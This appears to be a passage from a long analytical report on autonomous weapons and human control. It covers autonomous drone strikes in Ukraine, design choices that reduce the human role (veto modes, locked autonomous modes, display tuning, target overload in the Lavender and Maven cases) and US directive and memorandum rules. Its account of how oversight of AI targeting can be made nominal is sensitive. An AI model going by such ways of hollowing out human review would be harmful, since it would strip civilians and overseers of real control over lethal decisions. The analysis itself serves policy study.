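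In the test, soldiers near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, launched ten quadcopters with a "Terminator" mode for attacking anything their software recognized as a target within a set area. The drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then searched the area by themselves, according to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian account of the New Scientist story. Nobody could watch through their cameras or call them back. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said.

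Afterwards, the unit sent piloted drones to see what had happened. Kokhanovskyy described the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". There is no public video of the attack or other direct proof, according to 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, which draws on New Scientist and Ars Technica. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) also treats the story as unconfirmed.

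The later inspection is weak evidence of what the ten drones did. Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar were among the most heavily contested places on the front, and the piloted drones could have found soldiers and a truck that artillery or another unit had hit. McAuliffe also points out that, according to some reports, the drones were preprogrammed, so it isn't certain that they chose their own targets. If someone had loaded the position of a particular truck beforehand, the drones would have flown autonomously to a target that a person had chosen.

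If Kokhanovskyy's account is right and each drone could destroy one target, three of the ten succeeded. That is better than the 10–15% that operators reported for ordinary manual missions and about the same as the low end for highly skilled pilots. But with only ten flights, three successes are consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The other seven drones might have found nothing, crashed, or hit the same truck again, and the published accounts don't include how much jamming there was. The test suggests that software of that time could find and kill someone. It provides almost no evidence about whether the drones could tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a civilian, since they were set to treat everything they recognized in the area as a target.

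Ukraine didn't repeat the test, according to 24 Kanal, because its rules require a person to make the final decision to attack. Glavcom reports that the government has been discussing with defence companies whether to relax this restriction. The same rules affect Kokhanovskyy's current work on automatically intercepting Russian long-range drones, so he has a commercial interest in showing that full autonomy works. Major Danylo Polozhukho, whose drone regiment had no part in the test, told New Scientist that his soldiers use software to lock on and steer over the last few metres but always keep an operator involved.

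### The V2U

Russia's V2U, a small propeller-driven drone with a 2.9 kg warhead, has seen much more use. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates the drone's first known use in combat to February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. By mid-May, the Ukrainian drone expert Serhii Beskrestnov estimated that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day. Ukrainian military intelligence says the V2U can choose its own targets. It also suggested that the drone navigates by comparing its camera picture with stored images of the ground, which would let it find its way where satellite signals are jammed.

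But a pilot could also fly those early drones by hand over a mobile-phone network, because they carried the necessary equipment, including a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider. So the targeting software wasn't proof that the software had chosen the target in any particular attack. According to McAuliffe, versions that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications that would suggest a pilot. This is much stronger evidence of autonomy, though an operator could still have set a particular target before launch.

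Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. She points to the drones' lack of communications equipment, their onboard computer, which is powerful enough to run the software, and their behaviour over the battlefield. Her March 2025 study for CSIS had said that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine, but the V2U's first known attack had taken place a month earlier, so the study may have been out of date when it appeared.

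The most detailed account of the V2U choosing targets comes from the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. Beskrestnov said that seven of the drones seemed to detect vehicles outside a parcel office and people at a nearby market. They formed a circle, apparently identifying each other by the colours on their wings, and then dived. If the drones did choose the targets and the targets were civilian, Long War Journal offers two explanations. The software may have mistaken civilian targets for military ones, or it may have worked as intended, because its developers had programmed it to attack civilian vehicles on the grounds that soldiers on both sides use them.

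Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* calls the V2U "essentially impossible to jam". Having no link for an enemy to cut would be a real advantage, but it wouldn't show that the V2U hits more often than a piloted drone. If Russia really launched 30 to 50 a day, there were enough flights to calculate a hit rate, yet these accounts don't give one. The drones that Ukrainian experts can examine are also an unusual sample, because a drone that works properly destroys itself.

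### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported in August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that it failed to get around a nearby building and did not reach its presumed target, the station's propane tanks.

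The evidence for autonomy comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and investigators. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Drones from these attacks had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that anyone can buy for a few hundred dollars. The data on the module was not encrypted, so the experts could see stored pictures of the terrain and code for the kinds of objects the drone would attack. The reporters saw wreckage from two other drones, but their article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the recovered parts were its modules, but that doesn't show what the software did.

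Later accounts disagree about who chose the station:

- Meduza and The Insider, which both summarize the New York Times, say that people sent the drone to a specific station and that its software picked the final target there. McAuliffe agrees, and calls this a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting than the V2U's.
- Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, an opinion article calling for a treaty, says that operators programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a station. On this account, people chose the type of object as well as the place.
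- International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* says that operators sent it only to the "general vicinity" of the station.
- The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that the drone "independently selected" the station itself.

The first version is the most likely, because it appears in both of the summaries closest to the original reporting. The database labels the short OECD entry as AI-generated, and the program that wrote it may have merged the choice of station with the choice of tank. Yet the strongest wording has spread widely. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) has a headline that a reader could easily take to mean that nobody had chosen the station.

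Under the US definitions, the drone was arguably semi-autonomous if an operator selected the tanks at one station, since those tanks could count as a "specific target group". It was autonomous if the operator chose only the area and the software could attack anything it had learned to recognize there. The missing antennas show only that nobody steered the drone after launch, so they can't settle which kind of weapon it was.

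The strike is evidence of poor performance by the software, which missed the tanks because it couldn't get past a building. A pilot with a clear picture might have flown around the building, though one whose link had failed would have done no better. It's harder to say whether a pilot would have spared the three people. Someone watching the camera could have seen them and turned the drone away. But if people chose a petrol station in a city as the target, they had already accepted a serious risk to civilians, and there is little reason to assume they would have called off the attack.

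The Insider quotes Bondar as calling this the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. In her April 2026 report, she had already written that Russia kept using the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Those casualties may have been injuries, or investigators may have had too little evidence to say that software had chosen the targets.

### Better links and the pilots who remain

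Fibre-optic drones are the clearest evidence that an army can overcome jamming without removing the pilot. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, which carries the video and the pilot's commands. Radio jammers can't interrupt this connection, and the drone can fly behind a hill or down to the ground without losing the picture. In the earlier link calculation, this means that the pilot's skill affects the outcome of nearly every flight, unless the cable breaks.

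The reel adds weight, the cable can snag and limits the drone's range, and the drone still needs a pilot for the whole flight. But cable control would make a useful experiment, because it removes the radio problems while keeping the pilot. If ordinary pilots hit similar targets 15% of the time by radio and 60% by cable, jamming and lost signals would explain most of their failures by radio, and removing the pilot would be more drastic than necessary. If they hit only 20% by cable, the main problem would be the difficulty of flying, and software that takes over the final dive would help much more.

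Better radios can help too. The American company Skydio told CSIS that Russian jamming defeated its older reconnaissance drone, which used fixed frequencies, and that its replacement resists jamming. In 2024 another American company, Shield AI, tested its V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft in Ukraine against seven powerful jammers at once, and says it passed. On a later flight the aircraft went 95 km into contested territory, found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back its position for a rocket strike. It used software to track its location when satellite signals failed, but the radio link worked well enough for people to use what it found. These are the manufacturers' accounts, and such aircraft are far larger than a drone that an army expects to lose on every flight.

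A piloted final approach can also work over very long distances. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone is reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. It flies part of the route by itself, but its final approach is mainly manual, according to CSIS. One operator described a target more than 1,250 km away, though Ukrainian officials wouldn't say how the operator stays in contact with the drone. The 80% is a share of successful attacks, not a hit rate, so it might only mean that Ukraine sends more Lyutyis than anything else. Still, it's hard to reconcile with the idea that manual control makes such attacks unworkable.

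Full autonomy also remains rare. The Institute for the Study of War found that neither army was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025. In September 2026, McAuliffe wrote that there were no reliable counts, but drones with autonomous functions seemed to make up only a small percentage of those in use. Even that percentage includes drones whose targets a person has chosen. Ukraine has tried a drone in Crimea that picks targets with no radio connection to a pilot, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, but hasn't mass-produced it.

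Autonomous drones are rare partly because Ukraine's rules restrict them and both countries are still developing the software, so their rarity doesn't prove that they perform badly. Russia's choices may be more informative because it puts less emphasis on having a person verify each target, and it too still relies mostly on piloted drones. Anthony King, a University of Exeter researcher cited by Glavcom, thinks human control is still more effective at this stage of the war. That could change if the software improves faster than the control links do, or if one side runs out of pilots.

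## Design records: how makers work around the human requirement

Armies often ask weapon makers for faster attacks and for a person who decides on them, and the two are hard to combine. Britain's Project ASGARD, a network for finding and striking targets, is meant to "vastly increase the speed of undertaking lethal strikes", according to *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, an article by the campaign group Drone Wars UK. But the Ministry of Defence also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The group's *Killing By Code* calls this wording vague to the point of meaninglessness. The wording gives designers a lot of freedom to decide what the person does.

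An army also can't assume that its enemy will accept the same delay. Keith Dear told a House of Lords committee that regulators can impose "speed bumps" on every financial trader, but not on both sides in a war.

Designers have responded in at least six ways. Some of these designs have good military reasons, and their makers may not have been trying to get around a rule. Liu and Xu (2025) write in *Human-controllable AI* that for human authority to be effective, people's choices "must truly shape the ultimate outcome". We can apply this test to any of these weapons by asking how the outcome would have differed if the person had chosen otherwise.

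### Deciding before the weapon finds a target

The operator of a Harpy, an Israeli drone that finds and attacks radars, decides which area it will search. A different choice of area would change the outcome, so this is a real decision, but it rests on what the operator knew before launch. If the enemy has since parked a mobile radar beside an apartment block, nobody reconsiders the attack. Davidovic notes that Harpy's inability to assess harm to bystanders has caused some concern.

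DARPA's CODE programme for groups of drones leaves more decisions to the operator. Davidovic, drawing on Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, identifies three: drawing a box on the map for the drones to search, confirming the targets they find and accepting their plan of attack. If jamming stopped the operator from confirming targets or accepting plans, drawing the box would be the only decision left, much as with Harpy.

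Davidovic doubts that this would matter morally. She imagines a soldier who attacks someone because that person is in known enemy territory, wears the enemy's uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a friendly base. She compares this with an autonomous base defence that attacks anyone who meets the same conditions. If the data are equally good, she sees no significant moral difference between picking one target and describing a set of them. Any difference would depend on which arrangement works better.

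The weak point is the condition that the data are equally good. A soldier looking at the person can notice things that nobody put in the description. A description written beforehand works well for radars, because a radar can be identified by its transmissions and can't surrender. It is less reliable for people, who can become unlawful targets while still matching the description. Someone who is trying to surrender, for example, may still be wearing the uniform and carrying the launcher.

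### Replacing approval with a veto

Patriot's automatic engagement mode, like the most automatic setting of Aegis, fires at threats unless a person stops it. The system doesn't have to wait for approval, but it also fires if the operator is busy, confused or out of contact.

The careful reviewer from the earlier example approves 90% of the software's correct flags and 30% of its false ones. Suppose that flags now arrive so fast that the reviewer can judge only 60% of them in time. If the weapon needs approval, it attacks about 49 of the 90 real targets and 8 of the 45 other objects. If it can attack unless the reviewer objects, it attacks about 85 real targets and 26 other objects with the same reviewer and workload.

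The veto raised hits by almost three-quarters but more than tripled wrong engagements. A maker could truthfully cite the increase in hits and say that a person could still stop any attack. The tradeoff may be a good one for a ship facing real missiles, but it would be very hard to justify for a weapon searching a town. The more flags the reviewer can't get to, the closer the results come to those of a weapon with no reviewer.

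### Continuing after the link fails

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile can finish an attack after losing its communications link, as can small drones with terminal guidance in Ukraine. It can also change course by itself to avoid threats. Davidovic considers it close to the kind of autonomy that worries supporters of human control, but says it falls just short because people still choose its target.

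How much the person has decided depends partly on how long the weapon flies alone. A ship travelling at 30 knots covers about 460 metres in 30 seconds, so a missile that loses its link 30 seconds before impact should find the intended ship near its last known position. In ten minutes, the ship could travel more than 9 km in any direction, leaving the missile about 270 square kilometres to search. If several ships are in that area, the missile's software has to identify the one the commander chose, and so may determine which ship is hit.

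Designers also decide what the weapon does when it can't clearly identify its target. It could dive into the sea, return to a waiting area or attack whatever looks most like the target. An operator who doesn't know which they chose can't really consent to it. Letting the weapon continue without a link to its operator becomes a way around the human requirement if the weapon routinely sets off before anyone has identified a particular target.

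### Building an autonomous mode and locking it

South Korea's Super aEgis II gun turret can find, track and aim at people by itself. Its maker, DoDAAM, said "Our weapons don't sleep, like humans must" in everthing24's *killer robots soldiers that never sleep* (2016), a blog's copy of a BBC Future article. The company said its technology "plugs the gaps in human capability", including the inability to see in the dark. The specification in Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot* lists a detection range of 3 km by day and 2.2 km at night, and both manual and autonomous firing "with Safety".

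DoDAAM's engineers added a password to calm fears that the turret would open fire without warning, according to Asian Scientist Magazine's *Hello, World! Meet 10 Made-In-Asia Robots* (2017). In the BBC article, a DoDAAM engineer said the original version fired automatically, but customers worried that the gun might make a mistake and asked for safeguards. An operator had to enter the password and then give a separate command to shoot.

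The turret's customers asked for more human control, even though this slowed the turret somewhat. They may have had good reason. The company tested the turret in the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea, a guarded strip where nobody lives, but a buyer might want to put it at an airport or pipeline. According to the BBC article, things become more complicated where friend and foe could mix.

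The lock is a safeguard if a person gives a command for every shot. If the password only turns on automatic fire, the person makes one decision at the start of a shift, and the software then decides when to shoot. The turret would look the same from outside either way, so an inspector would have to check the software, the orders and who knows the password.

### Adjusting the operator

Davidovic's argument about displays and training is the most troubling, because it applies even when a person approves every target with plenty of time. Developers keep changing the displays and training until operators reliably reach the outcome the developers consider right. By the time the weapon enters service, the developers have adjusted the operators' judgment as well as the software, so the operators' agreement is much weaker evidence that the software is right.

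Her imagined system advises a ship's officers on how likely an object is to be a legitimate target. Its developers have trained it on as many as hundreds of thousands of images, and it identifies targets better than people do. The testers distrust the target next to the apparent school bus from the earlier example, as well as any target that appears while lights are flashing in the right-hand corner of the screen. Once the developers remove the misleading information, the testers correctly rely on the software more.

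Davidovic concludes that such oversight may be "pretend human control". She still thinks a weapon should obviously have a person confirm each target if that makes it safer. But she worries that the appearance of control distracts from other ways of governing these weapons, including not using AI at all in some cases, such as robots that use facial recognition to kill people.

The flashing lights she describes have nothing to do with the target, so removing them only takes away a distraction. But the object beside the target could matter a great deal, because although it isn't a school bus in the test, a similar object in the field might be. A developer who hides everything that resembles a bus improves the test result but makes the weapon more dangerous in the field. One way to judge a simpler display is to ask whether the missing information could ever have given an operator a good reason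 to refuse.

Testers can also measure the difference with d′ ("d prime"), a score psychologists use for how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart. They convert the approval rates for true and false flags into positions on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, and subtract the false-flag position from the true-flag position. Someone who approves both equally often scores zero. The table gives d′ for the careful reviewer and three possible new displays.

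| Display (illustrative) | Correct flags approved | False flags approved | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 90% | 30% | 1.8 |
| Makes targets easier to recognize | 99% | 30% | 2.9 |
| Makes the reviewer readier to say yes | 99% | 70% | 1.8 |
| Hides information the reviewer needs | 99% | 95% | 0.7 |

All three new displays would score 99% in a trial that included only real targets, even though only the one that makes targets easier to recognize has improved the reviewer's judgment. In Davidovic's example, the software is right every time the testers doubt it, so we can't tell whether their judgment has improved or they have just become more obedient.

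One objection to Davidovic is that all good training pushes people towards right answers. A pilot who learns to trust an altimeter in cloud hasn't lost control of the aircraft. Better displays can also give people more reason to disagree. On the Vincennes, a large screen that showed the airliner's altitude changing might have helped someone contradict the sailor who said it was descending. Her argument therefore shows that a high rate of agreement between operators and software is poor evidence of human control, but not that every adjustment weakens that control.

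### Adding targets until review is brief

Software can also reduce people's role in decisions by giving them more targets than they can examine properly. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that reviewers early in the war often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that the target was a man, even though the army knew that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time.

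The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers' and the army's accounts of how carefully people checked targets can't both be right. Records of how long each review took and how many reviews ended in rejection would help settle the disagreement.

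A short review would be tempting because it saves so much time. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At 15 minutes each, it takes 9,250 hours, or more than 1,150 shifts. But if reviewers checked only whether the target was male, they could catch only the women on the list and would approve every man the software had wrongly marked as a militant. On the officers' account, then, the software decided who was a militant, even though people approved the targets.

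The speed of the American attack on Iran has raised similar concerns. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026, according to The Washington Post, as cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, generated the coordinates for hundreds of them. Military Times adds that the platform used Anthropic's AI model Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike, so an officer who relies on that draft is using the software's own reasons to check its choice.

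A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average, but the time available to review each target depends partly on how many teams worked in parallel. Working around the clock, 50 teams would each have had 72 minutes per target, and ten teams about 14 minutes. Planners may also have reviewed many of the targets long before the war began. The average therefore doesn't show how careful the reviews were.

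On the first day of the war, an attack on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed between 157 and 168 people, most of them children. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarizes Bloomberg's reporting on a Pentagon investigation. According to the article, the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed it as a military site. An analyst had noticed some of the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

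Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials told Bloomberg the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time to finalize targets. They also said that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

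It is unclear how much the software contributed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon hadn't published its inquiry by late October. The New Indian Express stresses that the reporting doesn't show that AI independently decided to attack a school. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, had no inside knowledge but told Military Times that it was almost certainly a strike on coordinates someone had supplied.

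More review time would have helped only if people had used it to look beyond the database. According to Military Times, the school had its own website. Satellite images showed a playground and separate entrances. A reviewer who compared the target only with the old record would have approved it whether the review took 20 seconds or an hour. A fully autonomous weapon using that record would have hit the same building.

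### The moral crumple zone

When a weapon with a person in the loop makes a mistake, people tend to ask what the person did wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, compares the operator of an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the operator can absorb the blame for a failure, and so protect the system and its makers, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

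One of her cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall from which they never recovered. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, and it returned control to them just when the speed readings had failed. Bainbridge had described this problem in 1983 as one of poor design, but much of the public discussion of the crash was about pilot error.

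Makers and commanders have a reason to keep a person in the loop that has nothing to do with performance or safety. Approving a target can make a reviewer responsible on paper for what happens, even if the reviewer has only 20 seconds to decide. In Padilha's *RoboCop*, the company gets the same benefit because the public sees a man making decisions that software has already made.

The idea of a moral crumple zone shouldn't excuse every operator. The captain of the Gettysburg had other information suggesting that the approaching jets were friendly, and he could have held his fire. Blaming him is reasonable, provided the Navy also answers for the faulty IFF. Whether an operator is in a moral crumple zone depends on what they knew, how much time they had and whether refusing would have stopped the attack.

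After the Minab strike, former military officials told Semafor that "Humans — not AI — are to blame", as Military Times reported. But "humans" could mean the people who failed to update the database, those who shortened the schedule, those who cut the staff responsible for protecting civilians, or the officer who approved the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when. If only the officer who approved the strike is punished, the people who made that approval unreliable will have little reason to change anything.

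### Brimstone: a person put back in

Britain's Brimstone missile shows that designers can also give people more to decide. In 1992 the Royal Air Force (RAF) asked for a completely autonomous missile that could destroy armoured vehicles in any weather, according to Think Defence, a British website on military equipment. The RAF wanted crews to launch from a safe distance because enemy air defences could shoot down aircraft faster than Britain could replace them. Brimstone entered service in 2005 with a radar that could tell a tank from a truck. In trials that October, 30 of 31 missiles hit their targets.

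The missile was designed for use against large formations of enemy tanks. In Afghanistan, however, British rules required positive identification of targets, and FlightGlobal later described the radar seeker as "incompatible with the rules of engagement". The RAF had the missile modified to add what FlightGlobal in 2008 called a "man-in-the-loop" function. A person could now mark the target with a laser, and the missile would fly to the marked spot. The change cost about £10 million to develop, compared with £370 million for the original missile, and the new version entered service in December 2008.

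Adding a person doesn't seem to have ruined the missile's performance. Its maker, MBDA, claimed a mission success rate of more than 98% in Afghanistan and Libya, slightly above the 97% in the 2005 trials. But MBDA didn't publish the count behind its figure, and the trials were too small to detect a slight difference. They had 30 hits in 31 shots, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 83% to almost 100%. Crews under strict rules may also have fired only when they were confident of hitting. Neither percentage includes targets the crews had to leave alone because nobody could identify them.

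The laser requires someone to see the target and keep the beam on it, and cloud or smoke can get in the way. If the launching crew aims the laser, it loses some of the protection that the original design offered. The modified missile reduces the problem by combining laser and radar guidance. MBDA's *Brimstone 18* (2018) lists a laser mode for stationary targets, a combined laser and radar mode for fast-moving targets in cluttered surroundings, and a fire-and-forget mode for attacking several targets at once. In the combined mode, a person picks out the vehicle and the missile handles the difficult task of following it.

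However, Brimstone kept its autonomous mode, and crews can choose the mode in the cockpit. Justin Bronk, an air-power researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, called it the closest thing to a fully autonomous weapon seen up to that point in the war in Ukraine, according to *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*. The human decision therefore depends on crews' orders as well as on the laser, and a government could remove the person by relaxing its rules, without changing the missile.

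### Limits that preserve the decision

A commander who can't approve each target can still make a meaningful decision by limiting the area and duration of the search. Suppose a weapon searches a box 2 km on each side for ten minutes. The box starts with three civilian vehicles per square kilometre, another 24 civilian vehicles enter per hour, and the software wrongly flags 5% of those it encounters as targets. The weapon will encounter about 16 civilian vehicles, 12 that were there at the start and four that arrive during the search, and will wrongly flag 0.8 of them on average.

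Suppose a group of drones searches a box 10 km on each side for six hours. The box starts with 300 civilian vehicles. Its edge is five times as long, so vehicles enter five times as fast and another 720 arrive during the search. The software will wrongly flag about 51 of them all. The order to attack and the software are the same as in the small, short search, but the commander can no longer know roughly what the weapon will encounter and is mostly guessing.

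These limits also reduce performance, because the tanks that scattered before the drone swarm arrived might leave a small box. Designers can recover some of the lost hits by letting the swarm report the tanks' new position and request a new box, so that a person makes one decision instead of approving each tank separately. This works only while the swarm has a communications link, so a commander should also decide in advance whether it must stop if it loses the link.

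Where a person approves each target, a tested interface can help if the tests include wrongly flagged targets at about the pace operators would face in combat. If operators rarely reject those targets, the maker has to improve the display, slow the flow of targets or stop claiming that the operators are a safeguard. Testers should repeat the tests after major software updates, because an operator who has learned to catch one version's mistakes may miss the next version's.

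### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose a different standard in *Meaningful Human Command*. They argue that meaningful human control, as usually understood, requires constant oversight and the ability to intervene. Such control depends on a radio link that an enemy can attack, and it gives up much of the speed of autonomy. They want machines to fit into "mission command", under which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and why, set limits, and leave them to work out how.

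Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional unmanned ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers its commander three routes, with estimates of travel time, risk of detection and chance of breakdown. The commander chooses the partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report back if it becomes too exposed, and must notify the commander and recommend what to do if a detour adds more than 5% to the journey time.

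The proposal shows the commander several options and the trade-offs of each, which is more informative than a single recommendation to accept or reject. It also places responsibility on the commander and the unit, which could keep a junior operator out of the moral crumple zone. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment, so nobody can honestly claim that the machine alone was responsible.

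But an officer can delegate to a human subordinate partly because they share training and experience, and because the subordinate can question an order or face punishment for breaking the law. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust doesn't carry over to machines, and would replace it with the commander's confidence that the machine works within set limits. They also acknowledge that researchers haven't measured or even defined a machine's understanding of its orders. It would be risky to let a weapon interpret an order to "clear the village" before anyone can test its interpretation.

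The example also leaves out the hardest question, because the vehicle doesn't attack anyone. A bad route could kill the wounded soldier, but a route is much easier to check than a decision about whether a stranger is a combatant. To support using meaningful human command for weapons, the proposal would need a similar example in which the machine selects a target, and then a trial that counts wrong engagements.

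Even the ambulance mission shows a problem with setting limits in words. A fallen tree forces the vehicle into a detour that adds 7% to the journey. It sends a message, finds that it is out of contact and goes ahead. The commander approves the detour only when it is already under way. Hepworth and colleagues describe the detour as beyond the allowable limit, and present the vehicle's choice as a success. Yet the order only required the vehicle to notify the commander, so it isn't clear whether it needed permission. For a weapon that loses contact at the edge of its search area, the commander would have to decide before launch whether it needs permission to go further.

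## Orders, contracts and statements: how the pressure is documented

Under the 2023 edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a weapon that can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended must end the attack or get further input from an operator. If the enemy is jamming the link to the operator, the weapon must end the attack. The drone swarm that arrived to find the tanks scattered would have to give up, unless its commander had allowed for a wider search beforehand.

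A force scores fewer hits under a rule like this, so we expect people who want more hits to press for changing it. Orders, budgets, contracts and public statements record some of that pressure. An order shows what a government intends, a budget request shows its priorities, and a maker's statement mostly shows what the maker would gain. None of them measures the performance gap, since a defence secretary can sincerely believe that operators slow weapons down and still be wrong.

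### What the American directive requires

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that US policy does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, contrary to a number of news reports. Senior officials must approve some of these weapons before formal development and again before putting them into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

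| Weapon | Senior review? |
| --- | --- |
| Attacks only targets that an operator has selected, with no mode intended to be autonomous | No |
| Supervised defence of bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, firing only at equipment | No |
| Supervised defence of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, firing only at equipment | No |
| Autonomous, but uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against equipment | No |
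| Any other autonomous weapon, including one that also has a semi-autonomous mode | Yes, twice |

The second and third rows cover the cases where the argument from speed is strongest. The policy lets supervised defences fire without approval and exempts them from the extra review, so a maker can't blame the policy if someone has to approve every shot at an incoming missile.

The rule in the first row also gives makers a reason to keep an operator, since adding an autonomous mode means convincing senior officials twice. But because the exemption depends on intended use, makers also have a reason to describe a weapon as one that needs an operator, whatever its software can do. As a check on this, officials have to document why a weapon is exempt, and commanders need specific approval to use or modify it in a way that falls outside the exemptions. An auditor could compare the paperwork with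 what units do.

In the first review, officials check that the design allows people to exercise appropriate judgment and that the way the weapon chooses targets accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. In the second, they check that tests have covered realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do, and that programmers can quickly correct unwanted behaviour.

In an August 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called "appropriate" "a flexible term" and said there was no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". The right level could vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. This flexibility is sensible up to a point, but it makes it hard to show that any particular design breaks the rule. A force that cut its reviews from 15 minutes to 20 seconds could still call the remaining judgment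 appropriate.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews and approvals. The rest of the directive, including its sections on testing and human judgment, would still apply, but the senior officials would no longer have to verify that anyone had followed those sections.

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

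On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster, partly by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires the AI they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and calls for rigorous testing.

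The memorandum doesn't list the barriers, which could include the senior reviews, slow purchasing or a person's approval of each attack. Slow purchasing seems to be the main one. Trump complains that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" and gives the agencies 120 days to update their procurement so that they can get new AI models quickly. He never claims that operators make weapons slower or less accurate. The memorandum's only reference to human oversight is a complaint that competitors have little regard for it.

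The requirement for controllable systems protects the operator's role less than it may seem to, because neither controllability nor steerability, as defined, requires a person to approve a target. The memorandum defines controllability as being able to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". A supervisor with a veto would meet that definition, and arguably so would an engineer who reads a report of a wrong engagement and changes the software before the next mission. Steerability means being able to shape a system's behaviour towards a set of objectives, which someone could do entirely before launch.

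Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, said that the memorandum "could also herald a major change in autonomous warfighting policy". The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and no revised directive seems to have appeared publicly by early December. The Department may have missed the deadline, in which case the 2023 edition still applies, or it may have issued an update without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. Until a text appears, outsiders can't tell whether the reviews, the waiver or the rule about ending attacks has changed.

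A law passed for the 2024 budget year requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. Two later laws, also listed by the Congressional Research Service, require a yearly report through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the Department has approved and deployed, and notification of any waiver. These laws make it harder to remove a person from the loop without Congress noticing, though they don't require a person to be there.

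### How Congress has responded

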